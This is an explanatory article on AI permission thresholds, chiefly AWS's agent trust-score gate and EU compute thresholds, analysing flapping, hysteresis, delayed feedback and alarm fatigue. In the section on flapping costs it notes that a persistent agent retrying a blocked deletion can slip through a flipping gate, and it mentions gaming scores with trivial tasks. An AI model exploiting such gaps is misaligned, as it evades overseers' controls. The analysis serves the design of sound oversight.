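# Oscillation, hysteresis and cliff effects in threshold-triggered AI restrictions

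## How a risk score switches AI permissions on and off

A threshold-triggered restriction is a rule that takes permissions away from an AI system, or places duties on the people who build it, when a number crosses a set threshold. Companies use such rules on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. An agent with a poor record may lose the ability to change files, for example. Governments use them to decide which developers fall under safety law. In the European Union, a developer takes on extra duties once training a model has used more than a certain amount of computing. A rule for agents can take effect many times a day, while a rule for developers takes effect perhaps once in the life of a model. Both kinds of rule have the same parts, and both cause problems near the threshold, where a small change in the number leads to a large change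 in permissions or duties.

### The parts of the loop

Every such rule starts from a risk that nobody can observe directly. With the agent, the risk is that it will delete the wrong records or obey instructions an attacker has planted. With the developer, the risk is that a very capable model will cause large-scale harm, for instance by automating computer break-ins.

The rule therefore uses a stand-in called the *risk signal*, the single measured or estimated number on which the restriction depends. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 100. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%. A higher score means lower risk, so the restriction switches on when the score falls. AWS published the design without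 results from use.

For the developer, the signal is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of those chips at full speed, or about twice as many at the 50% utilisation more typical of a real run.

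Heim and Koessler connect compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to risk in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is strong, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". One of the links has since weakened. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, note that models now gain ability from computing done while they answer questions, and from data that other models generate.

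What the rule actually acts on is an *estimate* of the signal, and this part is easy to overlook. AWS computes its score over an agent's last fifty actions. Suppose an agent gets 40 for accuracy, 60 for safety, 40 for consistency, 40 for compliance and 20 for efficiency. The weighted total is

0.25 × 40 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.15 × 20 = 41.

If accuracy is the percentage of those fifty actions that came out right, two more failures, which may be due to chance alone, lower it from 40 to 36 and the total from 41 to 40.

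The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two formulas for the developer's estimate of training compute, C. The first is based on hardware. It is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H their peak speed, and U the share of that speed they achieve. The second, for some large language models, is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it trains on 16 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.02 × 10²⁵ if it trains on 17 trillion, just over. The legal total also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of any private synthetic data, so the formula gives most of it but not all.

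The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. With that margin, if the estimate is between roughly 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

A *cutoff*, or threshold, is the value of the risk signal at which a restriction switches on or off. Under the AWS design, an agent that already has write access keeps it at a score of 41 and loses it at 40. A rule may have several cutoffs, which divide the scale into *tiers*, ordered levels that each have their own permissions or duties.

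The *restriction* can be a lost permission or an added duty. A *runtime gate* automatically allows, blocks or escalates an AI system's actions while it is working. When the agent drops to the lowest tier, the gate blocks its tools for writing, executing and deleting. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties that follow: testing the model, assessing and reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. A developer may argue that its model does not belong in the class, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce these duties with fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines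 run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The restriction also affects later readings of the score, which creates a feedback loop. AWS scores the outcome of every tool call and feeds it back into the trust score. An agent without write tools can only read and list, which is probably easier to get right, so its score may recover for that reason alone. If recovery restores write access, the harder work returns, the score falls and the cycle starts again. Engineers use the term *limit cycle* for a steady oscillation that a feedback loop produces by itself, without any noise.

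The developer's feedback loop is slower and works through planning. A finished model's cumulative compute never goes down, so it cannot fall back below the threshold. But the developer knows the threshold before choosing the size of the next model.

### Three troubles near the line

*Flapping* is repeated switching between two states while the underlying risk has hardly changed. The agent hovering between 40 and 41, for example, may lose its write tools halfway through a job, get them back an hour later and then lose them again, without having become any more or less dangerous.

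*Gaming* is a different failure, in which someone deliberately influences the signal. An operator could give an agent fifty trivial tasks to raise its score, or a developer could choose whichever defensible method of estimating compute gives the lowest figure. Some signals are easier to game than others. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because using less of it, with the same methods, produces a less capable and therefore less risky model, whereas a developer might change a model's score on a particular benchmark with little change in what the model can do. A company that trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold does not seem to have cheated anyone. Whether or not the risk has changed, the records may show *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff, so bunching alone is not enough to tell whether the risk changed or only the signal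 did.

A *cliff*, which economists call a notch, is a jump in cost, duty or permission at a cutoff. It can occur even when the score has no noise and nobody is steering it. For example, a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ differ by only 2% in compute and are probably about equally capable and risky, but the law presumes that only the larger one poses systemic risk.

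These problems can make one another worse, but they need separate fixes. A large change in permissions at the threshold makes each switch more disruptive and gives people a reason to game the score. Slowing down switching does not affect a developer who chooses to stay below the threshold, and splitting one large step into several small ones does not stop a noisy score from repeatedly crossing each new threshold.

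Most fixes for flapping make the rule take past states or readings into account. Under a plain cutoff, the same reading always produces the same permission. Under *hysteresis*, the permission also depends on past states, usually through separate cutoffs for restricting and releasing. If an agent loses write access at 40 and regains it only at 46, then at 43 it keeps whatever access it had. The gap between the two cutoffs, where nothing changes, is the *hysteresis band*. A *dwell time* is a minimum time, or number of readings, that must pass before the state may change again. A *latch* keeps the restriction on after the signal recovers, until someone deliberately resets it.

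### Why rules use cutoffs at all

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a set value, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and entities that exceed the value face more regulatory scrutiny. The report acknowledges a weakness in this approach: "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries". Regulators in many other fields use thresholds with the same weakness. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get heavier supervision, and the EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

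Judging every case on its merits takes time and expertise, while comparing a number with a threshold takes very little of either. In the AWS design, looking up an agent's tier typically takes a few milliseconds, so the system can do it before every action, which no human reviewer could. A developer can work out training compute from figures it already has for its own budget. Training compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level exempts most universities and small firms without individual review.

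A fixed threshold also lets people know in advance which rules apply to them. How far in advance depends on what Bommasani and colleagues call determination time, the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate compute before training, but can get test results only once the model exists and count users only after release. A duty about how to train a model is of little use if the developer learns only after training that it applied.

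Enforcement is easier too, provided outsiders can check the number. Companies that rent out computing can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A rule may fail if the regulated party alone decides whether it is covered, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy on AI as a warning. The equivalent precaution for an agent is to put the gate outside the agent's own program, as AWS does, so that the block does not depend on the agent following instructions.

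Another argument for setting the limit early is that a company with a finished product has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable in hindsight, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A limit set beforehand leaves the company less freedom to do so. They concede that the pressure remains, because the company now has a reason to produce a low risk estimate instead.

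### A closer look or a final answer

Cutoffs serve two purposes, which require different levels of accuracy. A cutoff can be a *filter*, which picks out cases for a closer look, or a *risk acceptance criterion*, which determines whether a risk is acceptable and therefore whether an activity may go ahead. As an example of a risk acceptance criterion, British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable.

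Koessler and colleagues assign different roles to the cutoffs now in use for advanced AI. Compute thresholds should serve only as a filter. Capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do in tests, can serve as acceptance criteria, meaning that a model above the threshold is developed or released only with adequate safety measures in place. Thresholds on estimated risk would be the ideal criterion, but they think the estimates are still too unreliable to be used alone. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that the better the signal, the more burdensome and definitive the requirements it may trigger. They would also let some precautionary safeguards depend on compute, if the developer can drop them once closer study shows they are unnecessary.

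If errors are as likely to be high as low, a model exactly at the cutoff lands on the wrong side about half the time, whether the cutoff is a filter or an acceptance criterion. The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it causes, and that harm differs between the two uses. When a filter wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an evaluation, which exposes the mistake. An acceptance criterion can wrongly stop a harmless model, which keeps a useful product off the market with no later step to correct the error, or wrongly pass a dangerous model, which is then released.

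This is less reassuring when a filter misses a dangerous model, because the model is in effect accepted unless there is another way to catch it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute falls below the threshold. Without such a backstop, the threshold should probably be low enough that the filter also flags some models that aren't dangerous.

A runtime gate can serve as a filter or as an acceptance criterion. A gate that escalates an action to a person is a filter, and AWS uses one in its second tier, where a human approves high-risk operations. At a score of 40, though, the system removes the agent's write tools without further review, so it uses a weighted average of five rough measures as an acceptance criterion. That may be tolerable when the decision is small and the agent can regain the tools, but it would be much harder to defend for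 a decision that keeps a model off the market for months.

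## Why a single cutoff flips back and forth

An agent can repeatedly lose and regain its tools at a single cutoff because of noise, meaning chance movement in its score, or because of a delayed feedback loop between its permissions and its score. Users would notice much the same thing in both cases, but some fixes for noise make delayed feedback worse.

### Noise in the score

Take an agent whose true risk never changes. Suppose that each reading of its score is independent of the one before and has a chance q of lying above the cutoff. The permission flips if one reading is above and the next below, which has probability q(1 − q), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of a flip between two successive readings is therefore

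2q(1 − q).

If half the readings fall above the cutoff, the permission flips once every two readings on average. If 90% fall above it, the chance of a flip at each reading is 18%, and if 99% do, the chance is about 2%.

A rolling average, such as AWS's score over the last fifty actions, flips less often. Each new average shares forty-nine of its fifty actions with the previous one. If the actions are independent and count equally, the correlation between successive averages is r = 49/50 = 0.98, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. Nyberg, Lizana and Ambjörnsson (2017), in *Zero-Crossing Statistics for Non-Markovian Time Series*, give a formula that Stephen Rice found in 1945 for how often such a series crosses its own mean. If the values follow a bell curve, the chance of a crossing at each step is

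arccos(r)/π.

Geometry gives the chance of a flip for an agent whose true mean sits exactly at the cutoff. Two normally distributed quantities with correlation r behave like the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two axes separated by an angle of arccos(r). The shadows have opposite signs only when the arrow points into one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle, so the chance of a flip is 2 arccos(r) out of a full turn of 2π, or arccos(r)/π. With r = 0, the chance is one half, the same as for independent readings with q = 0.5. With r = 0.98, it is 0.064, or about one flip in 16 actions.

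The bell curve is only an approximation, because a count of successes moves in whole steps. The approximation can be checked with a simpler score than AWS's, the success rate over the last fifty actions, where an agent loses its tools if its score is 40% or lower. If the agent's true success rate is 40%, an exact calculation gives about one flip every 18 actions, which is close to the approximate result.

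These flips come in clusters because, just after a flip, a single success or failure can reverse it. In the success-rate example, the next action has about a one in four chance of doing so. A log would probably show several flips within a few actions and then a long stretch without any.

Averaging over 200 actions instead of 50 raises r to 0.995 and gives about one flip every 31 actions, so quadrupling the window only halves the flip rate.

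Distance from the cutoff helps much more. Let u be the distance between the true mean and the cutoff, and σ the standard deviation of the score, which is roughly how far it typically strays from its mean. Rawat, Morone and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Variance and Fano Factor for Arbitrary Level Crossings*, set out the standard result that the crossing rate of a smooth bell-curve signal shrinks by a factor of exp(−u²/2σ²). The same factor is a close approximation for the fifty-action average:

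| Distance from true mean to cutoff | Actions per flip, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 standard deviation | 26 |
| 2 standard deviations | 116 |
| 3 standard deviations | about 1,400 |

The standard deviation of a success rate measured over fifty actions is large, about 7 percentage points when the rate is near 40 or 50%. An agent that truly succeeds 54% of the time, well above a 40% cutoff, would still flip roughly once in a hundred actions.

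Noise also adds flips when an agent really does change. The same problem occurs in comparators, electronic circuits that switch when a voltage passes a set level. *Phase Noise and Jitter in Digital Electronics* (2017) describes "chatter", fast random switching that occurs when the noise moves faster than the signal at the threshold. Noise usually moves an agent's score faster than real change does. In the success-rate example, chance alone moves the score by 2 points at about half of all actions, while a real improvement may take weeks, so the agent will probably cross the line many times on its way up. Designers of industrial alarms plan for this, and even *OperAItor* (2026), a simulated chemical plant for testing language-model agents as operators, gives its alarms hysteresis so they don't repeatedly switch on and off near the limit.

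The disturbance can be far smaller than ordinary measurement error. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a simulated robot that must choose between two equally good corridors. A rounding error, or the order in which the program stores its options, is enough to tip the choice. If the robot replans at every step and nothing commits it to its previous plan, its first move can alternate between right and up even though its world has not changed.

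### Feedback that arrives late

Now suppose the score has no noise and measures risk directly, so that higher is worse, the reverse of AWS's trust score. It rises by *a* points a day while the agent has its write tools, because the agent takes on harder jobs, and falls by *b* points a day while the agent lacks them. There is one cutoff, *c*, and each switch takes effect after a delay of *d* days, for example because errors take days to come to light or a person has to approve the change.

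The cycle then runs as follows:

1. The score reaches c on the way up. The agent keeps its tools for another d days, so the score climbs to c + ad.
2. The restriction takes effect. The score falls and gets back to c after ad/b days.
3. The release also takes d days, during which the score drops to c − bd.
4. The tools return. The score climbs again and reaches c after bd/a days.

The distance from top to bottom is ad + bd, so

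swing = (a + b)d.

Adding up the times gives d + ad/b + d + bd/a, which simplifies to

period = d(a + b)²/(ab).

With a = 2 points a day, b = 4 points a day and d = 3 days, the score climbs 6 points above the cutoff and then falls to 12 points below it. This 18-point swing repeats every 13.5 days, even without noise. The agent has its tools for 9 of those days and lacks them for 4.5.

Control engineers call this arrangement *relay control* or *bang-bang control* because the controller jumps between only two settings, as a simple thermostat does when it turns a heater fully on or fully off. *Relay self-oscillations for second order, stable, nonminimum phase plants* (2018) uses the term *self-oscillation* for a relay loop in which every starting point leads to the same limit cycle. The agent's loop also behaves this way. Wherever the score starts, it overshoots by ad at the first upward crossing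 and repeats the same path from then on.

Laboratory equipment shows the same overshoot. In an experiment from *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018), a relay drove two rotating masses joined by a gear coupling. The relay was set to switch at 0.1 radians per second on either side of zero, but a delay in the control system made it switch at 0.2. The cycle was still stable, with almost no drift.

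The swing and the period are both proportional to the delay, so a shorter delay makes the score steadier but the switching more frequent. As the delay approaches zero, the score stays close to the cutoff and the permission changes at almost every reading. Control engineers call such rapid switching *chattering*, a term they also use for switching caused by noise. *Performance of FPGA controller in ISAC-1 accelerator chain* (2023), on the control system of a particle accelerator, notes that chatter can degrade a controller's performance and cause unnecessary mechanical wear. Separate cutoffs for restricting and releasing would slow the switching but widen the swing.

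Constant rates are a simplification, since a real score eventually levels off. The cycle continues only if the cutoff lies between the levels where the score would settle with and without the tools. If the score settles below the cutoff even with the tools, the agent keeps them, and if it stays above the cutoff even without them, the agent never gets them back.

A low score during the restriction is evidence about how well the agent reads files, but it is little evidence about how safely the agent would write them. The agent itself is unchanged when it gets its tools back.

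Averaging the scores, the obvious way to reduce noise, makes this cycle larger. Suppose the operator replaces each day's score with the average of the last five daily scores. When the score is steadily rising or falling, the average lags two days behind it, which raises the total delay from three days to five. The underlying risk now swings by 30 points instead of 18, and the cycle takes 22.5 days instead of 13.5. If the operator mistook the cycle for noise and averaged over more days, the swing would grow further.

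### Telling the causes apart in a log

A log of scores and switches is usually enough to tell whether noise or delayed feedback is causing the flips. If the cause is noise, the score hovers near the cutoff and the flips come at irregular times. With delayed feedback, the score overshoots the cutoff by about the same large amount each time and reverses direction a fixed time after crossing it.

The formulas also imply that each phase of the feedback cycle lasts longer than one delay, and that the whole cycle lasts at least four delays, because (a + b)²/(ab) is never less than 4. If a switch takes three days to take effect, flips an hour apart must have some other cause.

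Rawat and colleagues' analysis of signals that vary smoothly at random gives a statistical reason to look at the timing of crossings. When such a signal tends to oscillate, one crossing makes another less likely immediately afterwards, so crossings are more evenly spaced than they would be by chance. When it drifts slowly without oscillating, one long excursion past the threshold can bring several crossings close together. However, some signals that do not oscillate also cross certain thresholds at fairly regular intervals.

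Factories have applied the idea to their alarms. Wang and Chen, in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, look at how long each alarm lasts and how long passes before the next one. They treat an alarm as chattering if either time is under 20 seconds, which is usually too short for an operator to have done anything, or if either is nearly constant, because human responses would not be so regular. They measure regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the times by their mean, which gives 0 for perfectly regular events and about 1 for events that occur at random.

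Two examples come from a power plant in Shandong, China. One alarm went off when the readings of 54 temperature sensors on a generator differed by more than 8 degrees. It went off 1,117 times in 24 hours, each time for less than six seconds, which is typical of noise. The other alarm, for the water level in a heater, went off 244 times in 24 hours, with much more regular pauses, because the level itself was oscillating. It had done this since the plant opened more than six months earlier. But 101 of the pauses were shorter than 20 seconds, so noise was probably adding extra flips whenever the level crossed the cutoff.

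Regular timing shows that something is oscillating, but not that the restriction is causing it. The heater alarm only monitored the water level and had no effect on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems*, mention alarms that recurred every 43 minutes because a separate controller kept switching on and off. An agent's score could likewise rise and fall with the working week if the hard jobs arrive on Mondays. One way to check is to keep the agent restricted for a few cycles. The score should settle if the restriction was causing the oscillation, and keep rising and falling if the workload was.

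An operator who knows that feedback is causing the oscillation can use it to measure the system. Engineers sometimes start an oscillation on purpose. In relay autotuning, they use a relay to drive an unfamiliar machine into a limit cycle, then use measurements of the cycle to choose settings for a better controller. The operator can do a simple version of this with the agent's log. If the score rises by 2 points a day and overshoots the cutoff by 6, the delay must be about three days, even if nobody has measured how long errors take to come to light.

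### What flapping costs

The most visible problem is interrupted work. An agent exactly at the cutoff gets an average of 16 actions between flips, and many runs are much shorter, so a job that needs forty file changes will usually stop partway. A half-finished job can be worse than one that never started, for instance if the agent has converted half of a company's customer records to a new format. Restarting can also be a problem. *Speculative Thread Framework for Transient Management and Bumpless Transfer* (2018) describes signal-processing software in which a noisy switching signal can repeatedly stop and restart a filter, which starts from zero each time.

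A less visible risk is what the agent can do while the permission is on. With a noisy score, an agent whose true mean is one standard deviation on the wrong side of the cutoff still has its tools about 16% of the time. If it retries a blocked deletion until the permission returns, the deletion goes through, so a cutoff that flips back and forth may delay a persistent agent without stopping it.

In the feedback example, the agent spends three days of every cycle, or 22% of the time, with its tools available and its score over the cutoff. A monthly report could easily fail to show this, because the average score over a cycle is 3 points below the cutoff. Shortening the delay would keep the score closer to the cutoff, but the agent would still have its tools two-thirds of the time, because that share is b/(a + b), which does not depend on the delay.

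The third problem affects the people who receive the warnings. Wang and colleagues report estimates that chattering accounts for 10% to 60% of industrial alarms, and in one analysis of 75 alarm systems, the average was above 70%. At a unit of the Shandong plant, they counted an average of 119 alarms every ten minutes over a month, with a peak of 342. An industry guideline recommends no more than 144 a day, or one every ten minutes. Wang and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which operators lose confidence in the system and overlook the alarm that matters.

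The standard example of alarm overload is the July 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Two operators received 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before the explosion. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The case is weaker evidence about flapping, since many of those alarms may have been genuine.

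Hospitals have better measurements, from bedside monitors that sound an alarm when a vital sign crosses a set limit. Most of these alarms need no response. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Readings that briefly cross a limit and return would produce short alarms like these. Monitors also sound false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) had nurse scientists check 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive-care patients in San Francisco. The share that proved correct ranged from 3.3% to 68.7% across six types of alarm, according to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*.

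The most direct test of whether alarms that need no action slow people's responses comes from a children's hospital. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers filmed 36 nurses over 210 hours. They timed each nurse's response to potentially critical alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the patient's room, and counted how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16.0 minutes after 80 or more.

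That is a tenfold difference, but the last figure rests on only 27 alarms. On the general ward the medians were 9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes, with no steady rise, although the slowest quarter of responses did become much slower. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill each child was, so a busy nurse with a very sick patient could produce the same pattern without losing trust in the alarms. The researchers do cite psychology experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly.

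A much larger Swedish study found a smaller effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. When there were 48 more alarms an hour, staff took about ten seconds longer to confirm the less severe alarms and less than half a second longer to confirm the severe ones. However, confirming an alarm may only mean pressing a button, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were real.

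Interviews suggest that repetition itself is part of the problem. An intensive-care nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that when the same alarm had sounded for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another nurse recalled a colleague who missed a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure because the alarm for it was off. The patient survived but did not recover as well as the staff had hoped.

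People who supervise AI agents may well react similarly, though the evidence comes from nurses and plant operators. A reviewer who has seen an agent lose and regain its tools five times in a morning has little reason to look closely at the sixth notice. If the restriction takes effect only after the reviewer confirms it, a slower response also lengthens the delay d, which increases the swing in risk proportionally.

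## Separate cutoffs for restricting and releasing

A thermostat with a single cutoff at 20 degrees would turn the heating on or off every time the air drifted past that temperature. Most thermostats therefore use two cutoffs. For example, the heating might come on when the room cools to 19 degrees and go off when it warms to 21. Between those temperatures, it stays on or off as it was. Two cutoffs with a gap between them are the simplest form of hysteresis, and usually the first thing engineers try when a switch turns on and off too often.

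The electronic version is the Schmitt trigger. Otto Schmitt published the vacuum-tube circuit in 1938 in *A Thermionic Trigger*. The idea came from studying how impulses travel along squid nerves, and the device was first called a "nerve computer", according to the Bakken Museum's page *Schmitt Trigger*.

A Schmitt trigger compares an input voltage with a threshold and feeds part of its output back to the input. Once the output goes high, this feedback raises the input, so the outside signal has to fall well below the level that caused the switch before the output goes low again. Each switch in effect moves the threshold away from the signal. Software can do the same for an AI agent by storing whether the agent currently has its tools.

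Suppose the agent loses write access at a trust score of 40. With one cutoff it gets access back at 41, and with two it has to reach 46. Here are eleven readings in a row:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 43 | 41 | 40 | 42 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 43 | 41 |
| Access, one cutoff | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
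| Access, two cutoffs | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Using two cutoffs instead of one changes the agent's access twice instead of six times, but leaves the agent without its tools for six readings instead of three. The score is 41 three times, and under the two-cutoff rule the agent has access the first and third times but not the second.

### What the band guarantees

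Suppose no reading is ever more than E points away from the true score. The agent loses access only if a reading is 40 or lower, so its true score is then at most 40 + E. It regains access only if a reading is 46 or higher, so its true score is then at least 46 − E. Between the two events the true score must have risen by at least 6 − 2E. For a band of width h the required movement is

h − 2E,

and the same holds in the other direction. If the band is wider than 2E, noise alone cannot reverse a switch.

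Even with separate cutoffs, noise can trigger the first restriction. Suppose readings can be off by at most E = 2 points and the true score stays at 41. A reading of 39 removes the agent's tools, and the agent never gets them back because no later reading can exceed 43, which is below the release cutoff. A gap of exactly 2E between the cutoffs is also too narrow to prevent flapping. With E = 3, cutoffs of 40 and 46, and a true score of 43, the readings can alternate between 40 and 46 forever, repeatedly removing and restoring the tools.

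The same reasoning limits the total number of switches. Let V be the distance the true score travels over some period, counting every rise and every fall. Each switch after the first uses up at least h − 2E of that travel, and no stretch of travel counts twice, so

number of switches ≤ 1 + V/(h − 2E).

If E is 2 and the true score moves a total of 12 points in a month, a 6-point band allows at most seven switches and a 10-point band at most three.

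Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, prove the same bound for a different kind of switch. Eureka is a system of language-model agents for scientific research. It sometimes sets up a specialised agent for part of a task and later returns the work to a general one, depending on an estimate of which will be cheaper. They also prove that if the true signal moves by at most ρ points per step, two opposite switches are at least (h − 2E)/ρ steps apart, rounded up. If there is only one cutoff and the true value is exactly on it, they show that even arbitrarily small errors can flip the system at every step.

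The theorem is about how an AI system organises its work, not about safety restrictions. But its proof requires only a two-state rule and a limit on the error, so the theorem applies equally well to a permission.

### When errors have no limit

The weak point is the limit on the error, E, because most scores have no useful limit. An agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time could, in principle, succeed in all of its last fifty actions and score 100%. E would have to be 60 points to cover that case, and the band would have to be wider than the whole scale.

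Without a limit, a band makes flips rarer but cannot rule them out. Under a single cutoff, that agent flipped about once every 18 actions. Each action counts for 2 points, so it lost its tools at a success rate of 40% and regained them one step higher, at 42%. If it regains them at 46% instead, the score has to climb three steps. Close to the cutoff, the score is about as likely to rise as to fall at its next change. A fair random walk that has taken one step up reaches the third step before falling back to where it started only a third of the time. Allowing for a slight pull back towards the mean, the agent should switch about once every 55 to 60 actions.

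For wider bands, the crossing rates from the single-cutoff case give an upper limit on how often the agent switches, because it can regain its tools only when the score rises past the upper cutoff and lose them only when the score falls past the lower one. If the agent's true mean lies in the middle of a band four standard deviations wide, it switches at most once every 116 actions on average. At six standard deviations, the limit is once every 1,400. The real rates are lower still, because the score has to cross the whole band between switches. But a standard deviation here is about 7 points, so those bands would be 28 and 42 points wide, and an agent restricted at 40 would need a score of 68 or 82 to get its tools back. The noise in a fifty-action score is therefore too large for a band alone to remove without setting the upper cutoff unreasonably high.

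A single extreme reading, such as one caused by a logging fault, can also cross the whole band between the two cutoffs. Requiring several readings in a row past a cutoff, which is a form of dwell time, protects better against this.

### The feedback cycle gets slower and larger

A band does much less for flapping that comes from delayed feedback. Take the earlier cycle, in which the risk score rises by *a* points a day with the tools and falls by *b* without them, and every switch takes effect *d* days late. The top of the cycle is c + ad, as before. But the release now starts only once the score has fallen to c − h, and the score drops another bd points before the tools return. From top to bottom, the

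swing = h + (a + b)d.

In each cycle the score covers that distance once upwards at a points a day and once downwards at b, so the

period = (h + (a + b)d)(1/a + 1/b).

With a = 2 and b = 4, as before:

| Band (points) | Delay (days) | Swing (points) | Period (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| 20 | 3 | 38 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

With a 10-point band between the cutoffs, the score swings 28 points every 21 days instead of 18 points every 13.5 days. The operator may take the less frequent switching as a sign that the problem is going away, even though the swings are larger. The cycle continues even with no delay, because the score still has to move from one cutoff to the other and back.

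With separate cutoffs, the score still peaks 6 points above c, because the peak depends only on the rate of climb and the delay. The agent still has its tools two-thirds of the time, now in stretches of 14 days on and 7 days off. Its average score falls from 3 points below c to 8 points below. It still spends three days per cycle with its tools available and its score above c, but the cycle is longer, so that share of its time falls from 22% to 14%.

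To shrink the swing, the operator has to change one of the other terms. Cutting the delay from three days to one reduces the swing to 16 points, less than it was with no band. A gentler response also reduces it. If the gate removed only the right to delete files, and the score then rose by 1 point a day and fell by 2 points a day, the swing would be 19 points, though each cycle would take 28.5 days.

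The remaining option is a graded restriction. Suppose the gate sends some share of the agent's write actions to a person for approval, and the daily change in the score falls linearly from +2 at a share of zero to −4 at 100%. At a share of one-third, the score stays constant. An on-off rule cannot hold the share at one-third because it has no setting between zero and 100%.

Grading works only if it is gradual enough for the delay. Let the share rise in a straight line from zero to 100% over W points of score. By a standard result for feedback with a fixed delay, small disturbances die out if

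W > (2/π)(a + b)d,

which is about 11.5 points here. Over a narrower range the graded rule behaves much like a switch and keeps oscillating. For the score to settle without overshooting, W has to be at least e(a + b)d (with e ≈ 2.718), or about 49 points. So a company that replaces one cutoff with several small steps packed into 5 points of score has probably gained very little.

### Lockdowns switched on and off by hospital admissions

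Epidemic policy gives the best-documented example of a two-cutoff rule with a long delay. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, March 2020) simulated the spread of the virus through British households, schools and workplaces. In one scenario, social distancing and school closures started when new intensive-care cases reached 100 in a week and stopped when they fell to 50. Case isolation and household quarantine stayed in force throughout. Infections rose and fell in repeated waves, and social distancing and school closures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

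This simulation shows how large the effect of delay can be, though the researchers warned that people would probably also change their behaviour voluntarily. They put the lag between a restriction and its effect on hospital numbers at two to three weeks. If intensive-care cases had held steady at 100 a week, with the model's ten-day stays, they would have filled about 143 beds. In a run with the same "on" trigger and infection rate, but with restrictions ending at 25 cases a week, the simulated peak was 1,600 beds, roughly eleven times as many. The delay can explain a peak that high, because infections keep growing until the restrictions take effect. The gap between the triggers cannot be the cause, since it lies entirely below 100 cases a week.

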